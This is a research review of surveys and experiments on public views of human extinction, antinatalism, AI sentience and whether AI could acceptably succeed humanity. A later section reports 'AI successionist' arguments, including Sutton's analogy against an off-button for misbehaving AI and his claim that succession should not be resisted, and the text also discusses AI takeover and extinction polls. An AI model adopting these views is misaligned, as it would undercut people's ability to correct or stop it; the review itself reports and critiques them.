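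Participants' answers in the study by Schubert and colleagues may have depended on the cause they imagined, because the text did not specify the kind of catastrophe. A British participant who read that it "immediately" killed 80 percent of the world's population could easily have pictured a nuclear war. If most participants did, the results are mainly about a disaster that people inflict on each other, and participants might have answered differently about an asteroid. The causes people expect also change with the news. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was among the likeliest causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 percent did, while the figures for other causes hardly changed.

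Naming a cause seems to make people more worried about extinction. Before YouGov mentioned any causes in the 2023 poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war has a reason to worry about extinction.

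### Human and divine causes

In the YouGov table, likelihood and concern differ by no more than five points for every cause except an act of God, where they differ by 20. Many people apparently think God may end humanity but are not worried about it. They may expect something better to follow, or see no point in worrying about what they can't prevent.

For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how soon people expect the world to end, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much influence people feel they have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. After six pilot studies, they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 Americans, who were Catholic, Mainline Protestant, Evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. They also randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global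 risk, such as environmental or technological risk, and asked how severe it was, how much of it the participant would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions included spending 10 percent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that people who thought humans would cause the end saw the risks as more severe. People who thought a divine force would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. Those who saw the end as good were more willing to tolerate the risks, but they also supported extreme action against them more. The researchers could not explain this last result, which remained when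 they took religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking into account.

One possible explanation is that some of the extreme actions are upheavals in themselves. A person who believes that a better world will come out of the ruins of this one may like the idea of overthrowing the government, whatever problem it is supposed to solve. Researchers could check this by separating support for spending from support for overthrowing the government.

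People who expect a divine end might support extreme action less because they welcome the end or because they think nobody can stop it. The second explanation fits the results better, because people who saw the end as good supported extreme action more. *Apocalypse now?*, UC Irvine's announcement of the study, also reports that people who felt they had personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic interventions. Belief in a divine cause may therefore affect what people think they can do about the end more than how bad they think it would be.

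None of these links shows that beliefs about the cause change people's responses, because the researchers assigned the type of risk at random but could not assign beliefs. Someone already frightened of climate change, for example, may conclude both that the risk is severe and that humans will cause their own extinction. Billet and colleagues accounted for several traits, including neuroticism and political conservatism, but there may be other relevant traits they did not measure.

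The results are also only partly about extinction. Billet told the German broadcaster DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. A believer who looks forward to a restored Earth expects people to live on it. This may be why positive feelings about the end of the world are more common than approval of extinction. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 9 percent of Americans said that thinking about the end of the world made them feel more excited than scared, and another 22 percent felt equally excited and scared. Only about 7 percent of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed called human extinction good.

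### Whether a human cause makes extinction worse

Someone can believe that humans will cause extinction without thinking that a human cause makes it worse. No study appears to have tested whether people think it does by describing the same extinction to two groups and changing only the cause.

In research on smaller harms, people tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a pattern psychologists call omission bias. They also tend to be more upset by environmental damage when people caused it than when nature did. If these tendencies apply to extinction, most people would think it worse for a nuclear war to kill everyone than for an asteroid to do so. They would also judge someone who released a sterilizing virus more harshly than someone who withheld the cure for a natural one.

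These predictions may fail for a harm as large as extinction. A person who considers eight billion deaths the worst thing imaginable may not think them much worse when someone is to blame, and a participant who has chosen the top of a seven-point scale cannot give a higher rating. Omission bias also mainly concerns the wrongness of conduct, so someone could consider a nuclear war far more wicked than a failure to deflect an asteroid and still think the two outcomes equally bad.

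A human cause could also change answers to Parfit's comparison, but the direction is hard to predict. Suppose deliberate killing raises the harm of death in the earlier example from 100 to 120 for each percent of people killed. The further loss needed to make extinction uniquely bad then rises from 6,000 to 7,200. Someone who puts the further loss at 6,500 would find extinction uniquely bad after an asteroid impact but not after a deliberate attack, even though they think the attack is worse overall. But someone who thinks wiping out the species is a separate wrong from the killings would add this wrong to the second difference only, which makes them more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

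### Imposed, chosen and unintended childlessness

When humanity ends because nobody has children, people can choose separately whether to have children and whether humanity should end.

| How births stop | Do people choose to be childless? | Does anyone choose extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A natural virus sterilizes everyone | No | No |
| Attackers release a virus that sterilizes everyone | No | Yes, the attackers |
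| Everyone agrees to have no children so that humanity will end | Yes | Yes, everyone |
| Couples have few or no children, each for their own reasons | Mostly | No |

The sterilization condition described a catastrophe without saying what caused it, so it could belong to either of the first two rows. Only the last row resembles anything happening now, and there choice is hard to separate from inability. In *Declining Birth Rates in the US*, Hotchkiss and Partey (2026) found two reasons why newer generations of American women are less likely to have children. The desire for children has fallen sharply, but only in Gen Z, the youngest generation they studied. Medical difficulty in having children has increased among all women since the baby boomers.

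Even people who decide against having children may not be doing what they would most like to do. A couple who would have had a second child if they could afford a bigger home, for example, have made a choice, but not a very free or contented one. But in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, Cohen (2026) found that most of the reasons childless Americans gave in a survey were personal preferences, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more. Money was more prominent in Ipsos' *Population decline polling* (2025), which included parents who were delaying or had ruled out another child. Among 569 British adults who had put off or decided against having a child, 39 percent cited the cost of raising one, the most common reason, and 30 percent said that they or their partner did not want a child.

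A decline of this kind would also take a very long time to end humanity. The American birth rate in 2024 was 1.6 births per woman, while a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If the whole world had the American rate, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before, and the population would take around 33 generations, or a thousand years, to fall from eight billion to one million. Any of those generations could decide to have more children, so people who aren't worried about falling birth rates may not see them as leading to extinction.

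### What polls about birth rates can show

Americans are divided about whether falling birth rates matter. In Pew Research Center's *Growing share of Americans say fewer people having kids would negatively impact* (2025), 53 percent of 8,750 adults said that it would harm the United States if fewer people chose to have children, up from 47 percent a year earlier. In AP-NORC's *Few concerned with declining birthrates* (2025), a poll of 1,158 adults, 23 percent of white adults, 37 percent of Black adults and 42 percent of Hispanic adults called declining birth rates a major problem. The two results are compatible, since people can expect some harm without calling it a major problem.

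These opinions concern one country over the next few decades, and a person can worry about who will pay for pensions without thinking about human extinction. But the polls do show that many people judge whether an outcome is bad separately from whether anyone should interfere with the choices that lead to it. In the Pew survey, 56 percent said the federal government should have no role in encouraging people to have children. That figure and the 53 percent who expected harm add up to 109 percent, so at least 9 percent of Americans held both opinions. In the AP-NORC poll, only 12 percent thought that encouraging larger families should be a high priority for the government.

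If people reason about extinction in the same way, they could think it would be very bad for humanity to end by choice, but that nobody has a duty to have children to prevent it. A researcher who asked them only whether voluntary extinction would be acceptable could wrongly conclude that they don't care whether humanity ends, when in fact they are respecting people's choices.

### Antinatalism and voluntary extinction

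Antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong. If everyone acted on it, humanity would die out. The philosopher Matti Häyry accepts this consequence in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), but argues that his version supports only voluntary extinction.

Schönegger (2022), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, measured personality, depression and agreement with four antinatalist arguments. One of these, PsyPost reports, was that having children is wrong because humans do so much harm to each other, to animals and to the environment. The 194 participants tended to agree more with the arguments if they were more depressed or scored higher on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) or psychopathy. Schönegger found the same pattern in a follow-up study.

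The link with personality doesn't show whether the arguments are good or how many people accept them. Schönegger, Maier and Bastos acknowledge in *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* that early studies also used improvised, untested questions. They developed a standard questionnaire in four studies with 1,088 participants. They also mention a 2020 finding by Brown that people who are optimistic about the lives of future children are less likely to support antinatalism. This resembles the finding by Schubert and colleagues that people who expect a better future judge extinction to be worse.

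Someone who agrees that having children is wrong doesn't necessarily want humanity to end. They may be thinking about one couple and one child, and may never have considered what would happen if everyone stopped having children. To learn what they think of extinction, researchers would have to ask about it directly. No experiment appears to have asked the public to judge an extinction that everyone freely chose.

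The closest evidence is the reasons Coleman's participants gave for thinking extinction bad. They endorsed three most strongly: the pain of dying, the loss of human progress, and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. If people chose to stop having children, the pain of dying would mostly disappear, but the loss of progress would remain. The failure of duty might become even more important, because a generation that chooses to be the last has arguably failed in its duty, while one sterilized by a virus has not. Consent therefore reduces the harm to living people but increases their responsibility for the outcome, and it is unclear which would matter more to the public.

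Philosophers' opinions on this are also unknown. In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Torres invited philosophers to take a survey of about 50 questions. Torres wanted to know, among other things, whether it matters if extinction is completely voluntary or if a new species of humans replaces us. No results appear to have come out.

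The comments under the post are still useful for surveying the public. One reader pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be better than nothing or that it would be better than a world with people. Another complained that many questions required predictions nobody can make, and had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to perhaps most of them. If the public does the same, some neutral answers in extinction surveys may reflect uncertainty about the future rather than a belief that extinction is neutral.

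An experiment on voluntary extinction would be worth running because it would show more clearly than the sterilization condition whether people see any further loss in extinction. If 80 percent of people contentedly chose to have no children and humanity later recovered, there would be almost no harm. The first difference would therefore be close to zero, and the second would consist almost entirely of the further loss. Participants would then find extinction uniquely bad even if they thought the loss of the future was fairly small. In the sterilization condition, that loss had to outweigh the infertility of 60 percent of humanity.

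The researchers would have to state that the last generation is well looked after and make it believable that everyone chooses not to have children. If even 1 percent of people wanted children, 80 million people could carry on the species. Participants may therefore suspect that people were under some kind of pressure not to have children, and judge the pressure instead of the choice.

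## Whether people see AI as an acceptable replacement for human descendants

Only people who think AI successors would carry on something of value could see them as making up for some of the further loss in human extinction.

Let *R* be the value that a person assigns to humanity's successors, measured on the same scale as the further loss, *F*, and unrelated to *r*, the chance of recovery. A peaceful AI succession then leaves a loss of *F* − *R*. If a person thinks the AI systems are worth nothing, *R* is zero and the succession is as bad as an empty world. If *R* equals *F*, there is no net loss. *R* can also be negative, because a civilization of suffering machines may be worse than no civilization at all.

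The size of *R* depends partly on why a person minds human extinction. Suppose someone sets the further loss at 4,000, as in the earlier example, and divides it between future happy lives, future science and art, and the survival of human beings for its own sake. They expect as many machines as there would have been people, all living just as well. But they think there is only a 40 percent chance that machines can feel anything, and they count a machine's happiness half as much as a human's. These numbers are also invented.

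| What extinction would take away | Value lost | Share that AI would replace | Value replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 2,000 | 20% (40% × ½) | 400 |
| Science and art | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Human beings | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 1,400 |

For this person, *R* is 1,400 and the loss is 2,600. If they became certain that machines feel and started counting machines and humans equally, *R* would rise to 3,000. A loss of 1,000 would remain because the machines would not be human.

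No study appears to have measured *R*. Researchers could estimate it by asking people to score two painless endings, one with AI successors and one without, and taking the difference. The last generation would have to be equally well cared for in both. Otherwise people might prefer the ending with AI because machines could nurse the old, rather than because they value the machines themselves. Existing studies cover some of the beliefs that *R* depends on, such as whether machines can feel and how they would behave.

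### Whether machines could feel anything

The Sentience Institute, an American research organization, has tracked public views of AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports answers collected in late 2024 from 1,099 American adults, recruited to match the population. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 35 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 40 percent were not sure. On a separate question, 17 percent said sentient AI already existed.

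Lucius Caviola, who led the population ethics research described earlier, gives a lower figure in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast episode. He says only about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. The figures may differ because of the wording or the answer options, since many people who choose "not sure" might say no if they had to decide.

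Experts are much less doubtful. Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 of them about "digital minds", defined as computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least as great as a typical human's. Their median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that the first will exist by 2050. People who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them, but Caviola says AI researchers gave very similar answers in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues (2025), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. That survey recruited researchers who had published at the main AI conferences.

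The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the 23 percent is the share of people who answered yes, while the 90 percent is a probability. Someone who is "not sure" may think the chances are about even, and in the example above an even chance would put *R* higher than the 40 percent did. Among Americans in the AIMS survey, only the quarter who said AI could never be sentient have a clear reason to give machine happiness no weight.

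Two of the experts' other answers complicate the case for AI successors. They thought a computer simulation of a brain was more likely to be conscious than a machine-learning system, but expected the first digital mind to probably be a machine-learning system. The successors that companies are most likely to build may therefore be the ones less likely to be conscious. The experts were also divided on whether digital minds would have good lives overall, leaning only slightly towards yes. A member of the public who accepted every expert estimate could still be unsure whether *R* is positive.

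### Whether harm to a machine matters

People may believe that a machine can suffer and still care less about it than about a human or an animal. In an online experiment, 400 Americans read about digital humans, described as complete computer simulations of people with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales from 0 to 100, where 100 meant equal to a typical human.

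| | Intelligence | Capacity to suffer | Badness of harming one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 57 | 87 | 84 |
| Digital human | 77 | 54 | 44 |

Many participants evidently did not believe what they had read, since they rated the digital humans' capacity to suffer at little more than half the human level. The researchers think this disbelief is the main reason people care so little about digital humans. Their figures suggest that it explains about half of the 40-point gap between digital humans and chimpanzees in how bad participants thought it was to harm them. Across all the answers, each extra point for capacity to suffer went with an extra 0.65 points for the badness of harm. At that rate, the 34-point difference in capacity to suffer accounts for about 22 points of the gap. The digital humans' greater intelligence should have narrowed the gap by about 2 points, which leaves about 20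 unexplained. These could reflect a bias against beings made of silicon, or they could come from careless ratings, which make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

Some participants exchanged four rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the moral standing of digital humans, and their average rating for the badness of harming one rose from 44 to 57. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, because the average moved this much after one short conversation, many participants probably did not have settled views beforehand, and opinions about AI successors could be just as unsettled.

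In mid-2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 American adults what people would owe to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) if it developed the capacity to suffer (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). Most agreed that we would have to avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and about half agreed that we would have to respect its personhood. Fewer supported legal rights for AI.

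But people can object to cruelty towards a being without wanting it to replace humanity. The participants who rated harm to a chimpanzee at 84 out of 100 would presumably not think that a planet of chimpanzees made up for 84 percent of the loss of humanity. Concern about harm shows that people would give some weight to the suffering of AI successors, so *R* could be negative if those successors were miserable. It is weaker evidence that people would see happy AI successors as a gain. Most of the Americans in Spears's experiments treated a child's good life as a reason to have the child, but nobody seems to have asked people whether a machine's good life would be a reason to create the machine.

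### How moral people expect AI to be

Parents usually hope their children will be decent as well as happy, and people who think of AI as a descendant may judge it the same way. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people expect more intelligent AI to be more moral. They defined morality as support for the ethical values and behaviour that humans agree are important, so their question is close to asking whether AI would carry on human values.

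In one pilot study, 331 British participants read either that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human or that experts think it will never match human intelligence. Another pilot, with 374 people, described an imaginary system called OmegaAI, which had either found a promising vaccine in minutes or produced biological nonsense. Participants rated the AI's morality from 1 to 7 and then compared it with a human's, from −3 (much less moral) to +3 (much more moral).

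| | AI in general, less intelligent | AI in general, more intelligent | OmegaAI, less intelligent | OmegaAI, more intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality (1 to 7) | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Morality compared with a human (−3 to +3) | −1.65 | −1.16 | −1.60 | −0.76 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

In both pilots, people on average expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral, but still less moral than a human. The more intelligent OmegaAI had an average rating of −0.76. Anyone who thought it less moral than a human had to answer −1 or lower, so some participants must have thought it at least as moral.

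The descriptions of unintelligent AI may have produced part of the difference, because they said that AI does not really understand anything, and a reader could conclude that this includes right and wrong. Another pilot, with 362 people, avoided this problem. Everyone first rated a version of OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT. They were then randomly assigned to read about either a breakthrough that made it "super intelligent" or a breakthrough in its morality. Those who read about greater intelligence rated OmegaAI's morality higher than they had before.

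Many AI researchers would call this a mistake. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have goals that give no weight to anything people care about. If members of the public assume otherwise, they may expect superintelligent successors to have better values than the designers can guarantee. In that case, an accurate explanation of how AI could go wrong would lower *R*.

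People who read that AI in general would surpass humans trusted it more but also considered it more dangerous. When the intelligent AI was a particular system that helped make vaccines, trust rose even further and perceived danger fell slightly, though the fall was small enough to be doubtful. How people judge a superhuman AI seems to depend a good deal on what they imagine it doing. These participants were thinking about AI in the near future, and they might expect something different of systems that had existed alongside people for centuries.

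### Sentience, autonomy and threat

A civilization run by AI needs AI that can act on its own. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues tried to separate people's reactions to AI autonomy (the ability to govern itself) from their reactions to AI sentience (the ability to feel). In four experiments with 2,702 participants in total, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

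Describing an AI as sentient increased moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening, while the effect of sentience on perceived threat was inconsistent across experiments. Participants who read that an AI was sentient also tended to think it more autonomous, although the text did not support that conclusion. The reverse effect was weaker.

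These results suggest that people would be most reluctant to hand over to machines that run everything and feel nothing. Such machines would be autonomous enough to frighten people but would lack sentience, the quality that most increases concern for them. Describing the machines as sentient would probably raise *R* and might not raise fear. However, an earlier study that the researchers mention found that people were more frightened of an AI that could both think and feel than of one that could do only one. The experiments also measured reactions to AI that shares the world with people, and did not mention AI that replaces them.

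In the model, fear that AI will hurt people falls under harm to the living, and *R* covers only what comes afterwards, but participants may not separate the two. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 69 percent of American adults agreed that AI may harm people in the United States, and 65 percent that it may harm future generations. In 2023, 48 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Many people with these fears who read about a peaceful succession will doubt that it would stay peaceful, much as readers of the infertility scenario could suspect that someone would find a cure. A low rating for peaceful succession would therefore not prove that they see no value in the successors.

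People are less hostile when they believe that someone is in control. Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has subjective experience. Participants gave their reaction on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. When the text did not mention safeguards, 42 percent were supportive and 34 percent opposed. When it said there were no safeguards, 21 percent were supportive and 60 percent opposed. Saying that there were safeguards raised support to 48 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Saying that there were none had a much larger effect, possibly because people assume a company will have some unless they read otherwise.

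### Support for banning sentient AI

In the main AIMS surveys, most Americans who gave an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. Among them, support rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in late 2024. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another survey round in 2025 but gives no results.

In mid-2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis ran a supplement to the main survey. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 70 percent of respondents to the supplement supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The supplement dealt mostly with the dangers of AI, while the main survey that year dealt mostly with how people should treat AI. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 8 points higher in the supplement, a difference as large as the rise in the main survey between 2021 and 2024.

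How researchers recruit participants also affects the results. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis also put the questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, the website that supplied the British participants for Schubert and colleagues' experiments. In this group, 57 percent supported the ban, compared with 66 percent of the more representative sample. The Prolific participants also saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for it. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain most of these gaps. Myers and Everett recruited through Prolific, as did the researchers who asked about digital humans, so these studies may understate how much the wider public fears AI and cares about it.

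A ban on sentient AI would rule out the successors with the most to offer anyone who values happy lives. But people who support a ban don't necessarily consider such successors worthless. They may worry that sentient AI could be dangerous, or that its owners could make it suffer. People with the second worry assume that the AI's experiences matter a great deal.

Correlations in the 2023 supplement suggest that fear was the more common motive. People who favoured bans tended to see AI as a threat and to show less concern for how people treat it. However, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a significant rise in moral concern for AI between its 2021 and 2023 surveys, a period when support for the ban also rose. As AI becomes more prominent, the public may be taking it more seriously, both as a danger and as something that could be harmed.

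Some people may object to AI successors because they think machines exist to serve people. They may find it absurd for machines to take humanity's place, however safe, happy and virtuous the machines are. This objection may have little to do with fear or compassion. In the supplement, answers about whether AI should be subservient to humans were not clearly related to either attitude.

### Gradual replacement, merging and uploading

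AI could replace humans without being a rival species. Over many generations, people could add computers to their brains, copy their minds into machines, or raise AI systems within human families and traditions, until no biological humans were left. The slow pace would mainly benefit people already alive, who would have time to adapt and could live out their lives. The continuity between humans and their successors could increase *R*, because the successors would inherit more of what people value.

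No study appears to have tested how members of the public judge a gradual replacement by AI when its speed or the degree of continuity varies. A direct test could use four stories in which nobody dies early. AI would replace humanity over one generation or over twenty, and it would either keep human languages, art and memories or let them disappear. If people preferred only the slower stories, they would probably be concerned about people already alive. If they preferred the stories in which human culture survives, they would be judging the successors more favorably for preserving it.

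The evidence so far is indirect, and most of it concerns technologies that would blur the line between people and machines. The table shows the share of Americans with an opinion who supported three global bans. The 2021 figures come from a survey of 1,232 adults in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), and the 2023 figures come from the supplement on AI's dangers.

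| Global ban on developing | 2021 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience in AI | 58% | 70% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |

In 2021, people were slightly more eager to ban enhanced humans and hybrids than to ban sentient machines, and in 2023 support for the three bans was almost the same. If continuity with human beings made new forms of intelligence more acceptable, support for banning enhanced humans and hybrids should have been lower. Many people seem to think that mixing human and machine spoils the human part. They may also fear that the rich would enhance themselves and leave everyone else behind. Someone could oppose the technology for that reason and still think enhanced people were acceptable descendants.

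The three figures for 2023 may be so similar partly because some people agree with almost any statement. In the same survey, 71 percent agreed that they supported regulation to slow down AI and 37 percent agreed that they opposed it, which adds up to 108 percent. The survey's terms are also vague. One reader may take "AI-enhanced humans" to mean paralysed patients who control a cursor with their thoughts, and another may picture an army of cyborgs.

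The purpose of a technology affects how people judge it. In a 2016 Pew Research Center poll, about two thirds of Americans were worried about brain chips that would improve concentration in healthy people, and would not want one themselves. Sattler and Pietralla later found more acceptance of brain technology that restores normal abilities than of technology that exceeds them. A gradual replacement could begin with such repairs. People might accept each repair but still reject the eventual result if they were told about it at the start, so their approval of the early steps could not count as consent to the whole process.

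Mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, would preserve far more of the individual than any other route to a machine civilization. An uploaded person would presumably remember their childhood and love the same people, but 59 percent of Americans in the 2023 supplement opposed uploading. One of the two questions on the subject included the arguments that uploaded people could live longer and use fewer resources, but that perhaps "we are no longer truly human". Participants may have been repeating the argument against uploading, though they could easily have thought of it themselves.

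In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) found a milder reaction. They recruited 128 people through Prolific and showed them a website about two fictional characters whose minds live on after death, Nathan from the television series *Upload* and Simon from the video game *Soma*. Before the story began, slightly more people viewed uploading favourably than unfavourably, and views were more favourable than in research a few years earlier. The sample was small, and people willing to spend over an hour on such a website may be unusually curious about the idea.

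Nearly all the participants believed in using science and technology to develop human abilities, but the idea of an uploaded mind living in a robot body appealed to them much less. Just over half would choose some kind of physical body, and a substantial number said it would depend on what kind. Life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. These answers fit Finneron-Burns's view that human bodies are part of what people value in humanity, although people may simply be attached to the kind of body they are used to.

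Approval of uploading is also weak evidence that people approve of successors, because someone may want to be uploaded without thinking that machines in general are a good replacement for people. Thornton's participants saw staying connected to their loved ones as the main benefit. The researchers also describe a 2018 study by Laakasuo and colleagues in which people who were anxious about death were more accepting of uploading.

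The plot of *Soma* is much closer to AI succession. A meteor has wiped out life on the surface, and almost all that remains of humanity is a collection of brain scans in a black box called the ARK. Simon must launch it into space so that humanity continues. Thornton and colleagues asked participants how they would like to spend their own afterlives, but not whether humanity would survive if the ARK reached space. Answers to that question would have shown whether people regard digital copies of human minds as descendants or as a record of an extinct species.

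## What opinion polls show about public acceptance of AI succession

### Who argues for AI succession

Some people in the technology industry already regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 where some of these "AI successionists" met. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized it to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though not everyone there agreed with the idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool.

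Faggella's main argument is about consciousness, which he compares to a flame. He suggests that experience and moral value may be rarer and more precious than anything else in the universe. Humanity carries the flame now, but AI might carry it much further and experience kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. If so, he thinks it would be silly to insist on preserving the human species as it is. In terms of the model above, he believes *R*, the value of humanity's successors, could exceed *F*, the further loss when humanity ends.

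This argument fails if machines can't feel anything, because handing the world over to them would then end conscious experience. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* therefore considers whether AI successors would be conscious and whether they would care about art and philosophy. It also treats them as more acceptable if they are clearly distinct individuals.

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaves. According to *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article in Truthdig, he also argues that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. But something inevitable isn't necessarily good, so this argument gives people at most a reason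 to resign themselves to succession.

People at the symposium disagreed about what should survive. Transhumanists hoped to preserve some version of humanity through enhancement and mind uploading. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Someone could support one of these futures and be appalled by the others.

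The Vox reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist can reply that a conscious machine's happiness would be valuable to the machine. The objection gives people a reason to favour their own kind, but it doesn't show that AI successors would be worthless.

The reporter also writes that "most people are definitely not okay with" succession. This is plausible, but the article cites no survey, and pollsters do not appear to have asked the public directly whether AI should succeed humanity.

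### Futures that AI companies describe as success

The closest poll was conducted by Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures AI companies hope to bring about. Teslo (2026) reports the results in *Building an unpopular world*, and the descriptions in the table follow her summary of the questions.

| Opinion | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
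| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

None of these seven items involves people merging with machines or dying out. Three describe people becoming dependent on AI: the world without work, the AI-run future and the world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo links the world without work to a prediction by Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and rely on government welfare. Of the participants, 20 percent welcomed a world without work and 15 percent were unsure.

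Many participants seem to object more to AI being in charge than to AI existing. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 45 percent wanted no such AI at all, so at least 14 percent would reject its rule without rejecting its existence.

Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". She thinks they sense that these futures would gradually take away the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. She may be right, but participants may also have doubted that AI would go right. In a Quinnipiac University poll two months earlier, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders may read "a world without work" and picture losing their income without getting a utopia in return.

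Even if participants believed the descriptions, they were judging a world with people in it. Someone may hate the idea of living under AI because it would be humiliating or leave them no say in their own affairs. Those are harms to living people, so these objections are weak evidence about *R*. But a gradual replacement would probably require a long period in which AI ran things while people were still alive, and most of these participants would presumably object to that period.

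Pollsters could separate the two concerns by asking half the participants about an AI-run world in 50 years and the other half about one in 1,000 years. If opposition were much weaker for the distant date, participants would mostly be worried about themselves and their children. If opposition hardly changed, they would be more likely to care about who inherits the world.

Two other surveys touch on merging. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", which it described as far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Fifty-three percent considered expanding human capabilities and consciousness a good reason to develop it, making this the least popular of six possible benefits. A participant could endorse it while thinking only of a better memory.

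The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 65.9 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, while 64.4 percent agreed that it would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". These shares add up to 130.3 percent, so at least 30 percent of participants agreed with both statements.

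### Polls about AI and human survival

Several organizations polled people about AI as a threat to humanity in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for slower development. Most of the poll questions would make people think of violence.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Another 15 percent saw a small risk and 7 percent saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In total, 78 percent saw at least a small risk. However, the word "destroy" suggests an attack or an enormous accident, and few people would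 use it for a species that dwindled peacefully while its successors flourished.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent of them very concerned and 35 percent somewhat. This wording is broader because it also covers people no longer having children because they prefer the company of machines, though that is unlikely to be the first threat that comes to mind. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Thirty-three percent worried more about autonomous agents, and 52 percent about humans using AI, which would make AI a weapon rather than a successor.

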